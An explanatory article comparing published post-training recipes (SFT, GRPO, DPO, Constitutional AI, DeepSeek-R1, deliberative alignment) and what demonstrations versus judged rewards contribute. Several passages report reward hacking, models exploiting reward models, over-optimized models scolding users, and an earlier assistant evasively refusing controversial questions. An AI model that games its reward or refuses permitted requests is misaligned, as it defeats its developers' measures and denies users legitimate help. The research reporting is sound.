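# Demonstrations before judged reinforcement learning: how published post-training recipes divide the work

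## How demonstrations and rewards train a model differently

Post-training turns a language model trained to predict text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Most developers do it in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are prompts paired with written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Anthropic, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published recipes of this general kind, which differ in how much they rely on each step and in what scores the answers.

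### From a base model to an assistant

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has been trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling one token after another produces text that tends to continue the prompt as a web page would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the place of 2009 in the calendar. Tulu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model could already produce the fact, and post-training added the habit of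 answering.

The usual order of the steps goes back to InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers at a time, across 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their preferences. The last step was RL against that network's scores, on 31,000 prompts. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had already used this method for continuing text in a given style and for summaries. InstructGPT extended it to whatever tasks customers asked for.

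Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better than GPT-3 alone, and the SFT model did better still, though not as well as InstructGPT. RL therefore improved on SFT, but it also used a large set of human rankings that the SFT model never saw, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra human judgement. Almost every published recipe has the same problem.

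### What a demonstration teaches

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. As Lambert points out, this is the pretraining loss on different data. The one change is that developers leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

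SFT changes the model's token scores most where the model is furthest from the demonstration. If the model gives the demonstrated token probability $p$, the upward push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is close to its maximum when $p$ is near zero. SFT's great strength is that it can therefore teach the model an answer, a layout or a rule that it would almost never have produced unaided.

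The weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also come from its loss. The loss counts an equally good answer in different words as a miss, and it gives a plausible wrong answer no special penalty because that answer never appears in the data. During training, the model conditions on the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad start unless somebody has written demonstrations of recovery. The loss also doesn't fully match what people want from the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, judged by the loss on held-out demonstrations, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

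### What a reward teaches

RL starts from the model's own answers. In the form common to most recipes, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score $r$ of answers $y$ sampled from the model being trained, called on-policy samples. The second term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the score is only a proxy for quality, and a model that drifts far enough may produce answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking.

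The score can come from a verifier, a reward model or a judge. A verifier is a fixed program that checks an answer, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known result. A reward model, such as InstructGPT's, is a network trained on labelled or ranked answers to output a score. A judge is a language model that scores or ranks answers against criteria stated in its prompt. Recipes also use judges to filter examples and rank pairs.

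Whatever its source, the score is a single number for the whole answer, with no indication of which words earned it. The training algorithm has to turn that number into a push on each token. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. The push then depends on whether an answer beat the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

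$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can push any token.

DeepSeek trained its later reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with groups of 16 answers. If a verifier gives 4 answers in a group a reward of 1 and the other 12 a reward of 0, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group (4 × 1.73 ≈ 12 × 0.58). All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a pointless detour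 in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and only repetition over many groups can separate the two.

When only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. Lambert describes this as a bias in the formula, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Some researchers leave out the division, but Lambert says this weakens the signal from hard questions, where one lucky success may be what the model needs.

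When all rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from them. Whether it got all 16 answers right or all 16 wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean, and the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage is zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. If the recipe includes a drift penalty, it still acts on a group with equal rewards, but it only pulls the model back towards its starting point. Several recent recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. Lambert attributes this trend to longer training runs and to verifiers, which are harder to exploit than reward models.

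### Why demonstrations usually come first

RL can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's own samples. This is the main argument for a cold start, a round of SFT that gives RL a usable starting point.

Suppose the wanted behaviour, say a correct proof in the required layout, appears in 0.1% of a model's answers. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. Out of 100 questions, the model would learn from only one or two, and the rest would use as much computing but yield groups whose rewards are all zero. If a modest set of demonstrations raises the rate to 30%, the chance becomes $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or about 99.7%, and a typical group contains roughly five successes. The demonstrations only need to make successes common enough for RL to reinforce them, even if the model is not yet good at the task.

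The calculation assumes that the model is equally unlikely to succeed on every question, but questions usually vary in difficulty. A model could also average 0.1% by succeeding a fifth of the time on one question in 200 and never on the rest. On those easier questions, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 97% of the time, so a developer who finds them can begin RL there without demonstrations. According to Lambert, many reasoning recipes filter their questions before RL, keeping those that the starting model solves in 20% to 80% of attempts. The argument therefore shows that RL needs some initial successes, but not that they must come from SFT. A strong enough base model may produce them unaided.

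DeepSeekMath offers some evidence that RL makes a model give more often the correct answers that it can already produce. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, sampling 64 answers per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeek also drew $K$ answers to each question and measured how often the most frequent answer was right and how often at least one was. RL improved the first figure and left the second unchanged.

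That result fits the sampling argument well, but it is weaker evidence of a general limit on RL. DeepSeek used only questions from the SFT data and plain sampling, which *DeepSeekMath* gives as a possible reason for the result.

### Learning from fixed pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) lies between the two methods. It trains on pairs of answers to one prompt, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and generates nothing during training. Its loss is

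$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big),$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\Delta(y)$ stands for the log-probability of answer $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: measure how much more likely each answer has become than it was under the reference model, and widen the gap in favour of the preferred one.

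*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its loss from the RL objective. For any given reward, that objective has a known best solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives the reward that a model implicitly assigns to an answer, which is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss an ordinary reward model would use, with the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate score. The paper therefore describes its method as learning from preferences with a simple classification loss and no RL.

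The loss depends only on the gap between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have changed from the reference model, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69, because the model equals the reference and the gap is zero. If the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31. It drops to the same value if the preferred answer *falls* by 5 and the rejected one falls by 15. Lambert reports that in practice both often fall, and the freed probability goes to answers outside the preference data.

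DPO resembles SFT in using a fixed dataset and a loss that the trainer can compute directly, but it also has RL's reference model and ability to make an answer less likely. Rejection sampling also falls between SFT and RL. The model generates several answers, a scorer keeps the best, and SFT continues on those. DeepSeekMath compares such methods by where the training answers come from and how much weight each one gets.

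| Method | Where the training answers come from | Weight on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written demonstrations | Equal and positive |
| Rejection sampling | The model's samples from before this round of training | Equal and positive if kept, otherwise none |
| DPO | Pairs fixed in advance | Up for the preferred, down for the rejected; stronger when the model ranks the pair wrongly |
| GRPO | Fresh samples from the model in training | Up or down, according to the advantage |

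DeepSeek also tested some of these differences on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling from the continually updated model did no better at first than sampling from the original SFT model, but did clearly better as the two models diverged. This is fairly direct evidence that fresh samples help, at least in mathematics. GRPO did better still, which DeepSeek credits to its graded and negative weights. But GRPO's rewards came from a reward model in that experiment, while the rejection-sampling run used a plain check for correct answers, so the two runs differed in how they scored answers as well as how they weighted them.

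### The account to be tested

In a common account, demonstrations teach a model the format of a good answer and the rules it should follow, while RL trains it to apply those rules correctly in situations unlike the training examples, including ones designed to trip it up. Lambert's textbook assigns formatting and basic instruction-following to SFT. It also repeats "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", a blunter version from Chu and colleagues (2025).

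The two objectives partly support the account, because a model in RL trains on its own answers, including its mistakes, and the scorer can accept any wording that works. But they also give reasons to doubt it. RL samples answers only to the prompts that developers supply, so the model doesn't train directly on kinds of attack that those prompts leave out, and RL on a narrow set of questions may prepare a model less well than SFT on a wide set. A reward also cannot teach a rule that the model never follows in its sampled answers.

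Early results offer some support for this account, but they are far from conclusive. DeepSeekMath's RL stage used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, yet accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. But school mathematics in another language is still close to the training data, so this gain is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an adversarial user. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages although more than 96% of its training data was English, but it was compared with GPT-3, so the ability may have come from SFT rather than RL. A fair test would change only the training method, keep the prompts and scorer the same, and measure the model on cases that neither method had covered.

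## Where each recipe puts the judge

Writers use "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) for several different training methods. In judge-based reinforcement learning (RL), strictly defined, a judge model uses stated criteria to score the answers that the trained model generates during RL, and that score is the reward. This definition excludes verifiers, which don't apply such criteria, and judges that only label a dataset before RL begins.

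Suppose a developer wants an assistant to refuse dangerous requests without lecturing the user. In judge-based RL, the judge has that rule in its prompt and scores every refusal the model samples. The developer could instead use the judge to filter demonstrations: sample ten refusals, discard the preachy ones and continue SFT on the rest. The judge could also create preference pairs for DPO by picking the better of two refusals. Or the developer could train a separate reward model on the judge's choices and use it to score answers during RL.

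A reward model trained on a judge's labels scores fresh answers, as the judge itself does in judge-based RL, but the reward model isn't given the rule. It has only learned what the judge's preferred answers tended to look like, so a developer who changes the rule has to label new pairs and train it again.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls the two arrangements "canonical" and "direct" RLAIF. In the canonical version, a reward model learns from a language model's preferences. In the direct version, the language model itself rates each answer from 1 to 10 during RL. The paper's main argument for the direct version is that a reward model becomes outdated as RL moves the model being trained away from the early answers the reward model learned from. A developer can retrain the reward model periodically, but that takes time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024),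 the direct version also produced better-aligned answers. However, it requires a judge call for every sampled answer. With the batches that DeepSeek used for R1, 32 questions with 16 answers each, that would be 512 calls per training step.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a safety method for reasoning models, is a current example of the strict arrangement. GPT-4o scores the sampled answers, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and penalizing refusals of harmless ones. The method multiplies this score by a format reward based on checks of layout and coherence, so an answer with a format reward of zero gets no reward even if GPT-4o scored it highly.

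In judge-based RL, the judge can also supply only part of the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split OpenAI's example safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Only the safety part of that total meets the strict definition.

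### Five recipes compared

Of the five recipes in the table, only deliberative alignment, OpenAI's safety training for its o-series reasoning models, uses a judge to score answers during RL.

| Recipe | Source of the demonstrations | What scores answers | When it acts | On-policy RL? | Model taught the written rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A helpful model's answers, revised by that model under written principles, plus its ordinary helpful answers | A judge and human raters compare pairs; a reward model learns from both | Judge before RL, reward model during it | Yes | No |
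| Llama 3 | Mostly the model's own selected answers and other synthetic data, with a little human-curated data | A reward model trained on human rankings; Llama 3 as judge of data quality | Between training rounds, to select SFT examples | No, DPO instead | No |
| Tulu 3 | Public datasets and new synthetic answers | A judge labels pairs; a verifier checks answers | Judge before DPO, verifier during RL | Yes, with the verifier | No |
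| DeepSeek-R1 | Cleaned-up answers from an RL-only model, then selected answers from an RL checkpoint and data from DeepSeek-V3 | Verifiers and reward models; DeepSeek-V3 as judge of pairs and SFT samples | Judge while data is prepared, verifiers and reward models during RL | Yes | No |
| Deliberative alignment | A reasoning model's answers, written with the specification in the prompt | A judge with access to the specification | Before SFT as a filter, then during RL | Yes | Yes |

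The scorer in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) counts as a judge here because it has access to the safety policies when it rates an answer. The paper calls it a reward model, but BlueDot Impact's explainer, also titled *Deliberative alignment*, calls it a judge. The same judge filters the demonstrations, which on its own would be one of the looser uses. The strict label covers only the safety training, since OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful without any safety data and describes the judge's score as an additional reward.

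The other recipes do not meet the definition, for different reasons. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a judge labels pairs to train a reward model, and only the reward model scores general answers in RL. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses judged pairs for DPO, then switches to a verifier for RL. Llama 3 has no RL stage in which the model learns from freshly scored samples.

### Constitutional AI: writing the demonstrations

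Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the forerunner of these recipes, used written principles both to produce demonstrations and to judge answers, two years before deliberative alignment. An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because human raters had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted to replace tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarize, with a short list of readable principles. The method uses no human labels for harmlessness, though it keeps them for helpfulness.

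The supervised stage starts with a model that Anthropic had already trained by RL to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then follows a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful in its answer, and writes a critique about privacy and the law. It follows a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and this time advises against the hack. Anthropic ran this cycle four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

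People trying to provoke harmful answers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model imitating them wrote the other 140,335. Four revisions for each of the 182,831 prompts gave about 731,000 revised answers. Anthropic then ran SFT on a pretrained model using the original prompts paired with the revisions, without the principles and critiques. To preserve helpfulness, it added about 271,000 of the helpful model's ordinary answers to the training data.

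Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision, although small ones did better with a critique first. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements. Using more principles didn't raise harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues still favour using many because, they argue, more principles make the answers more varied and so give RL more to explore, but they did not measure that benefit.

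Bai and colleagues say the supervised stage is mainly meant to change the distribution of the model's answers, so that RL needs less exploration and less training overall. This is the sampling argument for a cold start, applied to reasoned refusals. The supervised model also generated the answer pairs used to train the reward model. Anthropic expected this to help because the reward model would then be trained on answers similar to those it had to score at the start of RL.

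The experiments don't show how much exploration the supervised stage saved, since every RL run with AI feedback began from the supervised model. Anthropic's comparison runs with human feedback began from a pretrained model, with no demonstrations, and still produced working assistants. Anthropic had previously used context distillation before such runs, which means generating answers with a guiding text in the prompt and then training on them without it. It dropped that step because RL brought much larger gains. The supervised stage may well have made RL more efficient, but these runs suggest that RL could have worked without it.

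### Constitutional AI: from comparisons to a reward

For the second stage, the supervised model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, usually a pretrained language model, received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers as options A and B. Anthropic didn't simply record the winner. It read off the probabilities that the judge gave to each option and used

$$q = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

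as the label. A reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, then learned to give each answer a score $s$. In the standard model of pairwise preferences, the predicted probability that A is better is $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that appears in the DPO loss. To match a label $q$ exactly, the two scores would have to differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label of 0.6 calls for a difference of 0.41, and one of 0.99 calls for 4.6.

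This explains a correction Anthropic had to make when it also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. Reasoning made the judge more accurate at picking the better answer, but the judge usually named a winner outright while reasoning, so the labels came out close to 0 or 1. RL on the resulting rewards taught the model to give extreme answers. Anthropic therefore restricted these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the direction of each preference but limits the score difference implied by each label to at most 0.41.

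Constitutional AI trained its reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. It then ran RL as in InstructGPT, on the earlier prompts and about 965,000 new model-written ones. Anthropic collected all the judge's labels before RL began, so Constitutional AI is canonical RLAIF and not judge-based RL. Bai and colleagues proposed updating the reward model with new AI feedback as the trained model changed, but left that for later work.

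### What reinforcement learning added

Crowdworkers compared the stages by holding open-ended conversations with the models and choosing between two answers at each turn. The supervised model was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was also more harmless than the model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was less helpful than either of these two models. After RL with AI feedback, the model was significantly more harmless than all the others, without a great loss of helpfulness.

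In a separate test, Anthropic sampled 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked provocative prompts kept out of training, and used a model trained on human ratings to score how harmful the answers were. These scores also fell steadily during RL with AI feedback, starting from the supervised model's level.

Demonstrations therefore moved the model towards the desired behaviour, and RL moved it further. But RL also used some 318,000 comparisons and nearly a million extra prompts that the supervised stage lacked, so the gain, like InstructGPT's, can't be credited to the training method alone. The gain also doesn't show that RL made the model apply the principles robustly, because the crowdworkers' conversations resembled those in the RL training data. The paper lists resistance to determined attacks as an open problem.

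The comparison puts the model trained on human feedback at a disadvantage. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who labelled the older training data had no such instruction and often favoured evasive answers, so the test penalized the model for a habit it had learned from those labels.

Models trained with too much RL also scolded users or added stock reassurance to most answers to provocative prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues describe this as over-optimizing the reward. They responded partly by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Changing a sentence in the judge's prompt is much easier than asking thousands of raters to relabel data, although a new reward model still has to be trained on the new labels.

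Short principles leave a lot to the judge's discretion. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer lets the judge decide what counts as harm, whereas a deployed product needs detailed rules about what to refuse and in what style. OpenAI separately criticizes Constitutional AI for using its rules only to generate training labels and never teaching them to the model. OpenAI is right that the model is never taught the text of the rules, but overlooks the supervised stage, where the principles also shaped the demonstrations.

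The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This is an accurate description of how the demonstrations changed. Both methods generate answers with rules in the prompt and remove those rules before SFT. Constitutional AI also discards the critiques, so its model learns only from finished answers, while deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning that refers to the rules and trains the model to reproduce it.

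## What a cold start gives and costs in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek came closer than Anthropic to measuring what demonstrations contribute to RL. In January 2025 it released two reasoning models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero by RL alone. R1 went through four stages: a first round of SFT called the cold start, RL on reasoning problems, a second and much larger round of SFT, and RL on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage. The paper appeared in Nature, and reviewers' comments led the team to add details about training data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

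### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on the base model

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek put each question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. It then trained the model with GRPO on problems in mathematics, code and logic, using only rewards from verifiers. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the tags. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

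DeepSeek kept reward models out of this training because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale RL. It had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, but gave them up because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and even harder to check automatically for correctness.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so part of the improvement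 came from allowing longer answers.

The base model's starting score of 15.6% helps explain why RL worked without a cold start. If every question were equally hard for the model, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. DeepSeek says that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions that RL could select. The same approach did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

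R1-Zero had no demonstrations in post-training, but its pretraining data may have contained something similar. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add such text on purpose. It also ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. This gain is unlikely to come from copying earlier reasoning models, although the model could still have learned from worked solutions written by people. Since the model had just 7 billion parameters, the experiment also suggests that size was not the only obstacle for DeepSeek's own small models.

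R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. After reasoning, it gave the final answer without explanation. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

### How DeepSeek made the cold start

R1-Zero had already shown that RL could begin without a cold start, which is usually justified on the grounds that RL needs some successes to reinforce. In the supplement to the Nature article, DeepSeek calls its motivation for adding one to R1 "primarily product-driven", saying that users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

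People shaped the style of the demonstrations, but most of the reasoning came from R1-Zero, and therefore from RL. DeepSeek collected reasoning questions, sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero, and kept those with a correct result and a readable layout. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then used their versions as examples to rewrite more answers, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general assistant, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and added a short written solution.

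However, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already trained V3, the editor, to imitate the checking and reflection of an R1-series model. Some of what V3 contributed to the cold start may therefore also have come from earlier RL.

Summaries of the recipe leave the size of the cold-start set unclear. DeepSeek says only that it contained "thousands" of examples, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which follows the project from GRPO to R1, finds the same figure in the first version of the paper. The supplement lists 7,655 programming problems collected for this stage but not how many were used in demonstrations, so any figure more precise than "thousands" is a guess.

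Both rounds of SFT in R1's training start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. For the second round, DeepSeek discarded the weights of the model it had trained by RL and kept only a selection of its answers. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, divides the training into three stages. Another review, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), describes it as alternating between SFT and RL, which makes it sound as if each stage continued from the last.

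### The other three stages

DeepSeek gives the models after the first three stages the names Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the base model after the cold start. To make Dev2, DeepSeek applied RL to Dev1 with the same kinds of verifier as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

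DeepSeek adds this fraction to the rest of the reward. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer whose reasoning is 90% in the right language earns 1.9, and a wrong answer in perfectly consistent language earns 1, so correctness counts for more. But GRPO compares answers within a group, and when all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only in the language score. Suppose half of them score 1.00 for language and the other half 0.98. The standard deviation is then 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with eight right and eight wrong answers in equally consistent language would have the same advantages. Small lapses in language on questions the model has mastered can therefore have as much influence as mistakes on harder questions.

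DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's data. Language mixing grew worse during RL when the reward was left out. Adding it kept the model to one language, left its AIME accuracy about the same and lowered its coding scores slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower scores because readers prefer responses in a single language.

DeepSeek generated reasoning data for the second round of SFT by rejection sampling from the RL-trained model, keeping only correct answers. Where no program could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, many of them reused from V3's training.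 DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on all 800,000 examples to produce Dev3.

In the last stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 with RL for 1,700 steps. Verifiers scored the reasoning problems throughout. For the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests, and two reward models scored these for helpfulness or safety.

### What the stage scores show

The table gives each model's starting point and scores in percent. IF-Eval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare answers to open-ended requests.

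| Model | Training | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 58.6 | 15.6 | – | – | – | – |
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT on V3-Base | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reasoning RL on Dev1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
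| Dev3 | SFT on V3-Base with 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Mixed RL on Dev3 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 and R1-Zero were trained separately from the same base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME. A few thousand demonstrations raised accuracy to 59.0% in Dev1, which had no RL, while 10,400 steps of RL raised it to 77.9% in R1-Zero. On this test, the cold start therefore taught the model far more than how to lay out its answers. Guo and colleagues describe Dev1's lower score as a partial degradation compared with R1-Zero and attribute it to the small cold-start set. "Degradation" is misleading because Dev1 did not start from R1-Zero.

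Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, but the cold start accounts for only about half of that gap. The cold start raised the base model's score by 13 points, while RL without demonstrations lowered it by 12. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and one fixed layout, and it became worse at following other instructions.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of putting a cold start before RL. The relevant comparison is between R1-Zero and Dev2, which had both. Dev2 scores 4 points lower on AIME and 14 lower on CNMO, but 13.5 higher on LiveCodeBench and 25 higher on IF-Eval. Dev2 looks worse at mathematics but better at code and instruction following, but the two RL runs differed in other ways. Only Dev2 had the language reward, and its answers were limited to half the length R1-Zero was allowed late in training. Dev2 also used less compute, since DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours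 on R1-Zero and 41,000 on all four stages of R1, not counting 5,000 for preparing SFT data. Any of these differences could explain the lower mathematics scores.

Some of the loss remained in the finished R1, whatever the cause. R1 scores 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scores 71.5% and R1-Zero 75.8%. Guo and colleagues mark R1-Zero's results on both as statistically significant. On AIME, R1 is 2 points ahead.

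The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is easier to interpret, because Dev2 continues from Dev1's weights. RL with verifiers added 15 points on AIME, 16 on CNMO and 6 on LiveCodeBench. It added 0.3 on IF-Eval and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, and ArenaHard fell by nearly 4. RL improved the skills it rewarded and did little for the rest. This counts against a broad version of the common view that RL makes a model better at applying whatever rules it learned from demonstrations. Dev1 had learned to follow explicit instructions moderately well, and RL on mathematics and code left that ability almost unchanged.

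Dev3 is harder to explain under the common account. It was trained from the base model with no RL of its own, yet it scored 78.1% on AIME, while Dev2, the RL-trained model that generated its reasoning examples, scored 74.0%. SFT can therefore pass on complex reasoning, not just format and rules. Dev3 probably did better partly because DeepSeek kept only correct answers, so its training examples were better than Dev2's typical output. RL was still essential because it produced the reasoning that Dev3 learned from those examples.

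### The preference rewards and their 400 steps

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. For each request, V3 compared two answers four times, in random order to cancel any preference for whichever came first. V3 had to write its own answer before comparing the two. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs, all on topics other than reasoning.

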